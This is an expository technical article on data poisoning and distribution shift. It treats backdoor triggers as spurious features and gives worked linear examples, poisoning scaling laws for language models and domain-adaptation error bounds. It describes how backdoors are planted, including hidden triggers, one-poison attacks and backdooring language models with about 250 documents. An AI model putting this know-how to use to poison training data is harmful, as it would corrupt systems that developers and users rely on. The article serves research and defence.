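# Data Poisoning and Distribution Shift in Deep Learning

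## What data poisoning and distribution shift are, and where they meet

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data, by adding or altering examples, to change how the trained model behaves. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data the model is used on. It can happen without anyone intending it, as when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training data.

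Deep learning has trouble with both data poisoning and distribution shift. Its models are large neural networks, which learn predictive patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons why such networks are open to poisoning: their training sets are too large and too varied for anyone to inspect, and they have enough capacity to memorise a few odd examples while staying accurate on ordinary ones. Learning from data in this way also makes the networks pick up coincidental patterns in the training set, which may not hold elsewhere.

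### Learning from one distribution, working in another

Supervised learning starts from pairs of an input x and a label y, such as a photograph and the name of the bird in it. A loss function ℓ gives a number that grows as the model's prediction f(x) gets worse. Developers would like a small average loss on the data the model will meet in use, but they do not have those data yet. They therefore minimise the average loss on the n training examples they do have:

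R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, and it works well when the training examples are independent draws from the distribution the model will face. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution shift as P(X, Y | E = source) ≠ P(X, Y | E = target), where E is the environment the data come from. A model with the lowest loss in the source environment may do badly in the target.

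The formula does not distinguish good grounds for a prediction from bad ones. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label wherever the model is used. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) expresses the difference as conditional independence, meaning that once the core features are known, the spurious ones add no information about the label. A common example is Waterbirds, a benchmark with 4,795 training photographs and one of those used in *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Most of its waterbirds appear against water and most of its landbirds against land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. A classifier can get most of the training set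 right from the background alone, but it will then fail on waterbirds photographed on land. These photographs form a minority group, a combination of label and spurious feature that is rare in training.

Distribution shift can arise without anyone designing it, for example between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

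The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A good part of the pooled score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, which helped because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ranked images by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of images from these two sites. A metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture helped, but most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital.

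Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by building training sets that kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only its split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures have wide margins of error, but all four uneven splits raised the score on the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar weakness in models for detecting COVID-19, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

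The usual names for shifts depend on which part of the joint distribution moves.

- In a covariate shift the inputs change, and the rule that links input to label does not: P(X) moves and P(Y | X) stays.
- In a label shift the classes become more or less common while each class looks as it did before: P(Y) moves and P(X | Y) stays. A disease that spreads after the training data were collected is an example.
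- In a concept shift P(Y | X) itself moves, and the same input gets a different label.

Real data usually mix these three kinds of shift, and the X-rays show some of each. Mount Sinai's patients were older than the NIH's and had more pneumonia, and its labelling software was more likely to count a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive case.

Spurious features blur the line between covariate shift and concept shift. If waterbirds appear mostly on water in the training photographs but more often on land at test time, the change is a covariate shift over whole images, because the bird still determines the label. However, the relationship between background and label has changed, since water is now a weak predictor of waterbirds. A model that relies on the background is therefore harmed as it would be by a concept shift.

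### The poisoned mixture and the kinds of poisoning

The standard formula for poisoned data is older than deep learning. It comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964 for samples with a share of bad observations:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

In Huber's contamination model, P is the clean distribution, Q is a distribution the attacker chooses, and ε is the poison rate, meaning the fraction of training examples that come from Q. With ε = 0.01 and 60,000 examples, about 600 come from Q. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) connects this model to data poisoning and also describes a stronger adversary, who inspects the clean sample and then replaces any fraction ε of it. Huber's adversary can only add examples, without seeing the rest. Someone who puts pages on the web and waits for a crawler is close to Huber's adversary, while an insider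 who can edit the dataset is closer to the stronger one.

Poisoning is itself a distribution shift under this formula, because the model trains on P_ε and is then used on P. The shift is tiny across the whole distribution, since no event's probability can change by more than ε, or one percentage point at a 1% poison rate.

The attacker's goal determines what goes into Q. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, such as one speaker's pronunciation of one digit. Subpopulation poisoning worsens the model's performance on a whole group of inputs that share some property, without affecting the others. Backdoor poisoning teaches behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes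 backdoors from training-only attacks because the attacker must manipulate both the training data and, later, the model's input. Routine monitoring of accuracy usually reveals an indiscriminate attack, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. A successful backdoor is harder for developers to notice because it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In dirty-label poisoning the attacker does, so a picture of a seven can enter the training set labelled as a zero. In clean-label poisoning every altered example keeps its correct label, so a reviewer who compares pictures with labels finds no errors. The clean-label setting applies when someone else does the labelling. NIST's example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence service but antivirus engines assign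 the labels. Backdoors exist in both forms, and NIST notes that clean-label ones typically need more poisoned examples.

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters soon followed. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from both. Their aim, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) later described it, was to cause as many errors as possible on test data that the attacker had not altered. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single well-placed training point raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%, though the attacker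 had to know both the algorithm and its training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg brought backdoors to deep networks in *BadNets* (2017). They showed that users who pay someone else to train a model could receive a network that performs very well on their own validation images but misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. Now that developers train models on web-scale data, an attacker no longer needs to be the one training the model, because anyone who can publish a web page can try to get data into the training set.

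### Why a trigger is a spurious feature

The link between the two subjects is closer than an analogy. Liu and colleagues treat the poisoned training set as one environment and the real world as another. Let Z stand for the trigger, with Z = 0 when there is none, and let t be the label that the attacker wants. In a typical backdoor attack, every poisoned example has the trigger and the label t, so

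P(Y = t | Z ≠ 0, poisoned) = 1.

In the real world the trigger has no bearing on the label, so

P(Y = t | Z ≠ 0, real) = P(Y = t).

A spurious feature predicts the label in one environment but not in another, and an attacker can create one by poisoning the training data. Suppose a training set has 60,000 images of ten equally common digits, and the attacker stamps a yellow square on 600 of them and labels them all "zero". An image with a yellow square is then always labelled "zero" in training, but only one time in ten in an environment where the square is unrelated to the digit. The attack shifts the overall training distribution by at most one percentage point, yet the probability of "zero" given a yellow square differs by 90 percentage points between the two environments. Empirical risk minimisation uses only the training data, so it cannot account for this difference.

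Other researchers had already made the connection. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes triggers as extra input features that an adversary correlates with the target, and *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) bases a defence on this idea.

Liu and colleagues' definition also requires that the core feature keep the same relation to the label in both environments. Clean-label poisoning meets this requirement if the picture fully determines its label, but dirty-label poisoning slightly violates it, because a few sevens are now labelled "zero". This small mismatch helps to explain why dirty labels are so effective. No model can fit those sevens from the shape of the digit, so training to a low loss pushes the network to use the trigger square. With clean labels the shape is already enough, so there is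 less pressure to learn the trigger. That would fit NIST's remark that clean-label backdoors need more poisoned data.

This similarity makes backdoors hard to detect. NIST cites a proof that they are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless one makes further assumptions about the attack. Without such assumptions, a detector that uses only the data cannot determine in general whether someone planted a feature deliberately.

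Backdoor triggers still differ from naturally occurring spurious features, most obviously in intent. A hospital's metal token appears wherever technicians put it, while an attacker picks a trigger that ordinary test data do not contain and supplies it when they choose. Triggers can also be much rarer. In Waterbirds, the misleading background appears in most of the training set, while Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues poison only 1% or 2% of theirs. Methods that rebalance large groups have few examples to work with when a pattern occurs in a handful of images. Finally, while the token does not change shape when radiologists start looking for it, attackers adapt their triggers. They have moved from visible patches to natural-looking reflections and patterns hidden by steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside an image.

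### Three measures on one test set

Researchers use different metrics for distribution shift and data poisoning, and a model can score well on one metric and badly on another. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds, and an attacker has caused it to output "landbird" whenever a photograph contains a small red dot. The counts below are invented.

| Group | Test photographs | Correct without the dot | Accuracy | Of those correct, called "landbird" once the dot is added |
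|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 441 | 98% | does not apply |
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 432 | 96% | 321 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 35 | 70% | does not apply |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 20 | 40% | 18 |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data from the training distribution. Here the model gets 928 of 1,000 examples right, or 92.8%. Worst-group accuracy, here 40%, is accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. If the four groups became equally common in use, the model's overall accuracy would fall to 76% even without an attack.

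Attack success rate is the share of attacked test cases in which the model does what the poisoner intended, but authors differ on which cases to count. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues count only pictures that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, which gives 339 of 452 waterbirds, or 75%. Liu and colleagues count every picture outside the target class. If the 48 waterbirds that the model already mistook for landbirds stay misclassified, this gives 387 of 500, or 77.4%. By this measure, a model with no backdoor that made the same 48 mistakes would score 9.6%. Small differences in attack success between papers may therefore come only from which cases they count.

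### Where the two problems meet

A distribution shift can expose a model's dependence on a pattern planted by poisoning. Suppose a share q of the inputs in use contain the pattern, and the model's error rate is a without it and b with it. The overall error is then (1 − q)a + qb. If a is 5% and b is 60%, a pattern in one input out of a thousand raises the error to 5.06%, which would be hard to notice. If the pattern spreads to 30% of inputs, which can happen without any further action by an attacker, the error becomes 21.5%, although the model has not changed. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) reports this effect in trained networks, which could learn a pattern from as few as one to three examples. Their accuracy hardly changed on ordinary test images but dropped markedly when every test image contained the pattern.

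A shift can also affect whether planted behaviour works at all. A sticker that served as a trigger in training may look different at an angle or in poor light. *Lilith* (2026) studies a model whose training data contain a single version of a trigger, while the attacker later uses unseen versions. It measures the "trigger generalization gap", which is how much weaker the planted behaviour becomes when the trigger changes. A large gap means the shift has partly disabled the backdoor. If the gap is small, altered triggers still work, so a safety test that tries only the original trigger covers a fraction of the inputs that would activate the backdoor.

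Remedies for the two problems can work against each other. Group robustness methods are meant to raise worst-group accuracy, often by giving more weight to examples that are hard for the model, since minority examples tend to be hard. Rare poison is also hard, so it can gain weight too. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues report a case in which this raised an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Data sanitisation, which removes suspected poison from a training set, can also remove minority examples because they look unusual. In their work, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 55% to 41%.

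Moayeri and colleagues found a related conflict outside poisoning. Adversarial training, which trains a model on slightly manipulated inputs so that it can handle them, made image classifiers rely more on backgrounds. Their explanation is that an attacker who can make only limited changes has to spread them more thinly when the model uses the background as well as the object. Relying on the background gives the model some protection against manipulation but makes it less accurate when backgrounds change.

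### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory gives guarantees and impossibility results that hold only under their assumptions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that consistent estimation is impossible under Huber's model when the contaminated share is constant, so more data of the same quality will not bring the error down to zero. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives exact formulas for the case where each training example has an independent probability ε of coming from the attacker and the clean labels follow a linear rule. Experiments are needed to determine how far such formulas apply to a large network.

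Controlled experiments can establish cause, because the researchers plant the pattern themselves and train a second model without it, but they cover only the datasets, models and attacks tested. Tests of detectors measure how much known poison a method finds and how many innocent examples it discards. A high score against earlier attacks is weak evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who has read the paper describing it. Field measurements cover the data developers actually use, and can show how much of it outsiders can change and which incidents have come to light. They rarely show what a poisoned page did to a particular model, because hardly anyone has a copy of that model trained without the page.

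## Theory: how a small share of poisoned examples changes a model

A tiny share of poisoned examples can change how a model responds to a planted pattern while barely changing its performance on clean data. Theorists have studied both effects in models simple enough to solve exactly, most of them linear. Their formulas show which properties of the data and the pattern make a small share of poisoned examples dangerous.

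### A planted pattern in a linear classifier

Yang and colleagues, whose image experiments found that networks can learn a pattern from one to three examples, also analysed a linear model of the same situation. Each input has two blocks. The first holds the core features, which are Gaussian with mean x_inv for the positive class, mean −x_inv for the negative class, and variance σ²_inv. The second is Gaussian noise of variance σ²_sp, with a fixed pattern, x_sp, added in a fraction γ of the positive examples. Linear regression fits the labels +1 and −1, and the sign of its output decides the class. The analysis assumes unlimited training data, so the results do not depend on which examples were sampled.

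The main test measures accuracy on negative examples that carry the pattern. This accuracy drops steeply as γ rises from zero, then levels off. The steepness depends on the pattern's signal-to-noise ratio, ‖x_sp‖²/σ²_sp, which compares the squared length of the pattern with the ordinary variation in the same coordinates. When the ratio is large, most of the drop occurs by the time γ reaches roughly the inverse of the ratio. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition, although the formulas are continuous and the drop becomes a true jump only if the noise vanishes.

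### A worked example

A case with only two input numbers makes the mechanism easier to follow. The figures below do not come from the paper. They are an original calculation for a special case of its model, with γ = 2q and no penalty on large weights. Let the label y be +1 or −1 equally often, and let

x₁ = y + noise of variance 1

x₂ = s + noise of variance v, with v = 0.0001

where s is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it is not. The pattern occurs in a share q of all training examples, always with y = +1. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 1/v, or 10,000.

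Least squares predicts y with ax₁ + bx₂ plus an intercept. Setting the derivatives of the average squared error to zero gives two equations for the weights:

2a + qb = 1

qa + (q(1 − q) + v)b = q

For small q the solution is a ≈ 0.5 and

b ≈ q / (2(q + v)).

Without the pattern, the best prediction is x₁/2. This averages 0.5 on positive examples, whose label is 1, leaving a gap of 0.5. The pattern occurs only in positive examples, and a weight of 0.5 on x₂ would close the gap for those that carry it. But any weight on x₂ also adds its noise to the prediction for every other example. If q is far below v, a large weight would add more error than it removes, so the weight stays small. The weight is almost 0.5 if q is far above v, and 0.25 if q = v.

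| Share q of training examples with the pattern | Weight b | Accuracy on negatives without it | Accuracy on negatives with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.00001 | 0.045 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 0.250 | 84% | 69% |
| 0.001 | 0.455 | 84% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 84% | 50% |

In a training set of a million examples, these shares correspond to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 poisoned examples. Most of the damage occurs between 10 and 1,000. The tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1% does only four percentage points more damage, because at 0.1% the pattern's contribution of about 0.5 already nearly cancels the average of −0.5 that x₁ contributes on a negative example, leaving the classifier close to guessing.

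The attack success rate at q = 0.001, counted over all negatives, is 46%, against 16% for an unpoisoned model.

Distribution shift enters through p, the share of negative examples that carry the pattern in use, which is zero in training. At q = 0.001, accuracy on negatives is

0.84(1 − p) + 0.54p ≈ 0.84 − 0.31p,

where 0.31 is the difference before rounding. With the pattern on half of the negatives, accuracy falls to 69%. At q = 0.00001 the slope is only 0.02, so the same shift would cost about one point. The damage therefore depends on the amount of poison multiplied by the size of the shift, and a measurement of either one alone can look reassuring.

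The formula also implies that weight decay, which adds a penalty of λ(a² + b²) to the training loss, can reduce the pattern's effect. In this example, λ = 0.01 cuts the pattern's weight from 0.455 to about 0.045 and restores accuracy on patterned negatives to 82%, without visibly reducing accuracy on clean data. The penalty mainly shrinks the pattern's weight because x₂ has a variance of only about 0.001 in training, far less than λ, while x₁ has a variance of 2. Yang and colleagues find similar benefits in two ranges of their parameters, and also find that adding Gaussian noise to the inputs weakens the pattern's effect in most cases. In their plots, though, noise lowered accuracy both with and without the pattern, because it also blurs the core features.

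Weight decay has a less obvious drawback. The formula doesn't depend on whether a pattern is planted or real, so the penalty would shrink the weight on a rare core feature just as much. This could stop a model from using a faint but reliable sign that it needs to recognise an uncommon disease.

The example makes the problem easier for both the attacker and the defender by giving the pattern its own coordinate. In a photograph, a trigger shares its pixels with the object and the background, and a deep network has to learn an internal feature that separates the trigger from both. The relevant signal-to-noise ratio is then the one inside the network, which changes during training. Yang and colleagues state that they do not claim their analysis generalises to neural networks. The analysis identifies quantities that experiments can vary, but the threshold of q ≈ v is not a safe poison rate for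 any real system.

### How rare and how strong a trigger can be

If the pattern has size s instead of 1, both in training and in use, its effect depends on qs²/v. An attacker can therefore compensate for a rarer pattern by making it larger. A pattern that is ten times rarer needs to be about 3.2 times larger to have the same effect.

One poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves this for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The poisoned example points in a random direction and has the highest label the model can output. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given clean example, so this direction serves the same purpose as the quiet coordinate x₂. The backdoor works with high probability if the example is long enough, and the length the theorem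 requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples.

That requirement limits the practical threat, because an example much larger than all the clean ones is easy to exclude by capping the size of inputs, and pixel values are already capped. The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the strength of the penalty and the size of the training set. However, its condition is only a sufficient one, so smaller triggers may also work.

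Another extreme in the worked example is v = 0, where b is about 0.5 for any small share q above zero. A string of characters that never occurs in clean text comes close to this case. This may be one reason why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share, as in experiments that planted backdoors in language models with about 250 documents.

Strengthening the trigger in the training data can make an attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study regularised linear classifiers on data from Gaussian classes, with a fixed ratio κ of features to examples. They keep the trigger used at test time fixed and vary only its strength in the training data. Attack success rises with training strength up to a peak and then declines.

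The two-number example reproduces this peak. If the pattern has size s in training but size 1 in use, its weight is approximately

b ≈ qs / (2(qs² + v)).

A large pattern needs only a small weight to close the gap of 0.5 in training, and if the pattern is smaller at test time, the model still multiplies it by that small weight. At q = 0.001, the attack is strongest at s ≈ 0.32, where accuracy on patterned negatives falls to 28%, compared with 54% at s = 1 and 75% at s = 3. A change in the trigger after training can therefore strengthen or weaken the attack. A higher signal-to-noise ratio makes a pattern more harmful only if the pattern stays the same size at test time.

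Flynn and colleagues also prove that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction in which the clean data vary least, which fits the role of v in the example. They also show that accuracy on clean data increases with the trigger's training strength, an effect absent from the example. It is caused by a noise floor proportional to κ, which vanishes when examples far outnumber features, so the effect does not appear in a calculation with unlimited data. The proofs cover the squared loss in closed form, and the accuracy and attack results extend to other convex losses. Experiments with ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, showed the same phenomena, so the peak is not confined to linear models.

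### What poisoning does to performance on clean data

In the worked example, poisoning at q = 0.001 raises the mean squared error on clean data from 0.5 by only about 0.00002. Large-scale poisoning of a language model can do more general harm. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured how quickly that harm grows with the poison rate, then looked for a theory to explain the result.

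The researchers trained models in the style of OLMo, an openly documented family of language models, at five sizes from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a large corpus of web pages. The poison was short chat exchanges in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the reply was either random characters or French text instead of a normal answer. They inserted these exchanges at random points between clean documents and measured the poison rate ε as a share of all tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. Poison equal to 5% of the clean tokens therefore gives an ε of 4.8%. Full training runs ranged from 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model to 39.9 billion for the largest.

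Although the poison contained a trigger, the outcome of interest was not the backdoor. It was perplexity on clean text the models had not seen, where perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token and a lower value is better. Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same architecture, token budget and training schedule. The measure of damage is

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of its clean twin) − 1,

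so Δ = 0.02 means 2% higher perplexity. At a matched token count the poisoned model has also seen slightly less clean text, and this loss of useful data is part of the measured damage.

The results roughly follow a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the damage, ε is the poison rate, and the exponent a is not a whole number. Halving the poison rate would halve the damage if a were 1 and quarter it if a were 2. Both a and C changed during training, and at the end of the planned training budget both were higher for larger models. A higher C increases the damage at every poison rate, but a higher a makes the damage fall faster as poison becomes rarer, so whether a larger model is more robust than a smaller one depends on the poison rate.

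### Why a smooth loss gives a quadratic law

A fractional exponent is surprising because ordinary smooth training should not produce one. Suppose training minimises a weighted average of the clean loss and the poison loss,

L_ε = (1 − ε)L_P + εL_Q,

and suppose the clean loss L_P has a minimum at parameters θ₀ and curves upwards from there in every direction. If the losses are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near θ₀, a small amount of poison moves the learned parameters by

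θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −εH⁻¹g.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at θ₀, and g is the gradient of the poison loss there. The parameters move in proportion to ε, and they move furthest in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat. But the clean loss has zero gradient at its minimum, θ₀, so a small step away raises it only in proportion to the square of the step. The increase in clean loss is therefore generically proportional to ε². Under these conditions, only whole-number powers of ε can appear, and the first-order term is zero, which Halder and colleagues call the analyticity barrier.

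Estimating an average is the simplest example of the barrier. If clean values average 0 and a fraction ε of the data is poisoned with values that average 10, least squares returns 10ε. This adds 100ε² to the squared error on clean data, which is 0.01 at a poison rate of 1% and 0.04 at 2%.

Halder and colleagues conclude that a fractional exponent generally indicates something non-smooth in the training problem. The theorem supports this only for sufficiently small ε, and the threshold can be very small. The two-number example is smooth in the required sense, and its clean loss is quadratic in q as long as q is far below v. However, a hundredfold increase in q, from 0.0001 to 0.01, raises the extra clean error only tenfold, from about 0.0000063 to 0.000063, so a power law fitted over that range would have an exponent of about 0.5. A fitted fractional exponent is therefore evidence of non-smooth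 behaviour only if the measurements extend to low enough poison rates, and it is hard to know in advance how low that is.

### Heavy tails, truncation and two exponents

The non-smooth mechanism that Halder and colleagues propose combines heavy-tailed data with truncation. In heavy-tailed data, very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Their model uses a quantity U that exceeds t with probability t to the power −q\*. The tail index q\* is unrelated to the share q above, and a smaller q\* means a heavier tail. With q\* = 3, one value in a thousand exceeds 10.

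Truncation cuts every value above a threshold τ back to τ, which limits how much a single example can influence the result. A high threshold preserves more of the clean signal in the tail but also gives poison more room. Let the error from lost clean signal shrink like τ^(−β) and the influence of poison grow like ετ^γ, where γ is now an exponent and no longer Yang and colleagues' fraction. The two are balanced when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and squaring the resulting error gives damage proportional to

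ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

This exponent can be fractional because the best threshold changes with the poison rate ε and grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If the threshold were fixed, the problem would remain smooth.

To obtain exact results, Halder and colleagues use a regression with P parameters and D training examples, where each example affects only one parameter. A clean example provides information about its parameter with a strength that depends on U. A poisoned example has a wrong label, shifted in proportion to τ, so the attack uses all the shift the threshold allows. The outcome depends on how many examples each parameter receives.

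Suppose P/D stays fixed, at 1 for instance. Each parameter then gets one example on average, and at a poison rate of 1% about one parameter in a hundred gets a poisoned one. There is not enough clean data on that parameter to outweigh the poison, so its estimate is wrong by an amount of order τ. The average squared error from poison is therefore of order ετ². Truncation costs about τ^(−q\*), since it affects only the few parameters that receive a value above the threshold. The best choice of τ leaves damage proportional to

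ε^(q\*/(q\*+2)).

Now suppose instead that D becomes much larger than P before ε becomes small. Every parameter receives many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts each estimate by about ετ, and because this dilution happens before squaring, its contribution to the error is of order (ετ)². With the matching truncation error, the best threshold leaves damage proportional to

ε^(2−2/q\*).

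The answer depends on the order in which the two limits are taken. The table compares the exponents for q\* = 3 and includes the quadratic law for smooth losses. It omits the constants in front of each power, so the third column shows how much the scaling differs but does not predict actual losses.

| Setting | Exponent | Value of ε to that power at ε = 1% | Damage that remains after halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
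| Few examples per parameter | 3/5 | 0.063 | 66% |
| Ample data per parameter | 4/3 | 0.0022 | 40% |
| Smooth loss | 2 | 0.0001 | 25% |

The first value is about 29 times the second. The exponents also matter when deciding how much to spend on cleaning a dataset. Removing half the poison removes 60% of the damage when data is ample, but only a third when there are few examples per parameter. The exponent for few examples per parameter stays below 1 for every tail index. For very heavy tails, with q\* below √5 − 1 (about 1.24), the ample-data exponent becomes the smaller of the two.

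Simulations of the model agreed with both formulas for tail indices from 1.5 to 4. At q\* = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1.0 to 0.5 as the ratio of parameters to examples increased. These simulations confirm the model's mathematics but provide little evidence about its realism. In a neural network, each example affects many parameters at once, and extending the results to that case remains an open problem. The exponents also describe the best possible threshold for each poison rate, and a developer would need to know how much of the data was poisoned to choose that threshold.

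### From the solvable model to language models

Language-model training does not normally include an explicit threshold of this kind, but Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time takes its place. They approximate the loss by a quadratic function near a late point in training. In this approximation, after training time T, the model has learned a direction in parameter space with curvature λ to a degree of 1 − exp(−λT). It learns steep directions quickly and flat ones hardly at all, so T acts as a cut-off on the inverse curvature 1/λ, much as τ does on the data. Longer training extracts more clean signal from the flat directions but also gives poison more time to move the parameters along them.

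This produces a fractional exponent only if the inverse curvatures are heavy-tailed. Halder and colleagues estimated a tail exponent of about 0.33 from the spectrum of a model with 168 million parameters, trained on up to 3 billion tokens, but some of the relevant range was numerically unreliable. The argument also needs assumptions about how the clean signal and the poison are spread over the flat directions, and they acknowledge that experiments have not yet confirmed several of them. Their results for the regression are exact, but they present the link to language models as a modelling hypothesis.

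A harder problem is that the approximation Halder and colleagues use for the damage produces a fractional power only when the training time T grows as ε shrinks, in proportion to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). They assume that their training runs were about as long as this formula requires, but each comparison in the experiments used the same training length for every poison rate. At any fixed T, the approximation contains only terms proportional to ε and ε². The linear terms arise partly because a real model does not stop exactly at the minimum of its validation loss, so the loss still slopes slightly along the valley floor. If the linear and quadratic terms are positive, their sum would look like a power between 1 and 2 even without heavy tails. This would not explain the smaller models, whose fitted exponents started near 1 and fell towards 0 during training.

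The two limits are also a reason to be cautious about extrapolating the observed law. Halder and colleagues expect it to hold only while ε is at least about as large as the effective ratio of parameters to data, and the exponent may change below that level. Attackers who want a backdoor usually use much lower poisoning rates than these runs, whose rates were chosen to make general degradation visible.

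## Theory: learning guarantees when data are both corrupted and shifted

The formulas above each describe one model under one attack. Learning theorists have also tried to prove guarantees that hold against every attack or every shift of a given kind. Such a guarantee puts an upper bound on the error but does not predict it, and most of the guarantees below apply to classifiers much simpler than neural networks.

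### A bound on the error after a shift

Suppose a developer has labelled data from a source distribution but only unlabelled data from the target, where the model will be used. Shai Ben-David and colleagues bounded the target error in this situation in work published in 2006 and 2010. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard later form of the bound:

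target error of h ≤ source error of h + disc + λ

Here h is the trained classifier, and F is a class of candidate rules. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in F achieves, so it is low when one rule works in both places. The discrepancy, disc, is the divergence term:

disc = max over f in F of (Pr_target[h ≠ f] − Pr_source[h ≠ f])

It measures how much more often h can disagree with some candidate rule in the target than in the source.

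To prove the bound, let f\* be the rule with the lowest joint error. In the target, h can be wrong only where f\* is wrong or where h and f\* disagree. They disagree at most disc more often in the target than in the source, and in the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the source error from labelled data and the discrepancy from unlabelled data. But λ depends on the target labels, and in general nobody can estimate it without them.

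### What poison does to each term

An original example shows how poison affects the bound. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and F contains two rules. The shape rule uses the bird's shape and is always right. The dot rule gives the same answers, except that it labels every bird in a photograph with a red dot a landbird. Clean training photographs have no dots. After deployment, 30% of photographs have one, equally often for both kinds of bird, so the two rules give different answers on 15% of inputs. The attacker adds photographs of waterbirds with red dots, labelled "landbird", to the training set.

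| Training data | Rule learned | Source error | Discrepancy | Joint error λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Shape | 0% | 15% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 2% poison | Shape | 2% | 13% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| 2% poison | Dot | 0% | 13% | 2% | 15% | 15% |
| 15% poison | Dot | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Poison raises the source error of the shape rule, which is the correct one. This makes the dot rule look better in training and also raises λ. The discrepancy falls because the source now contains inputs on which the two rules disagree. In the last row, both measurable terms are zero, but the model is still wrong on 15% of target inputs.

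An attacker can also raise the discrepancy. If 30% of the clean training photographs already had dots, with correct labels, the discrepancy would be zero. If an attacker then added enough undotted photographs for the additions to make up 10% of the training set, the discrepancy would rise to 1.5%.

Rare poison can reduce the discrepancy only slightly, however. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the discrepancy in the example would still be at least 14.9%. The danger is greater if the developer reweights the training data to resemble the target, a common way to reduce the discrepancy. Stavropoulos warns that reweighting can increase λ by any amount. In the example, raising the weight of the dotted photographs from 2% to 15% of the training set turns the third row into the fourth.

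### The error that corruption makes unavoidable

Theorists use two main models of an adversary who corrupts training examples. In both, η is the poison rate, the share of examples that are corrupted. From here on, ε is a small extra error that more data can reduce.

- Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, affects each example independently. With probability 1 − η the example is clean, and with probability η the adversary chooses both the input and the label.
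- Nasty noise, from a 2002 paper by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, corresponds to the stronger adversary described earlier alongside Huber's model, who inspects the clean sample and then replaces about a fraction η of it with anything.

A nasty adversary can therefore remove inconvenient examples, such as the few waterbirds photographed on land, as well as plant new ones.

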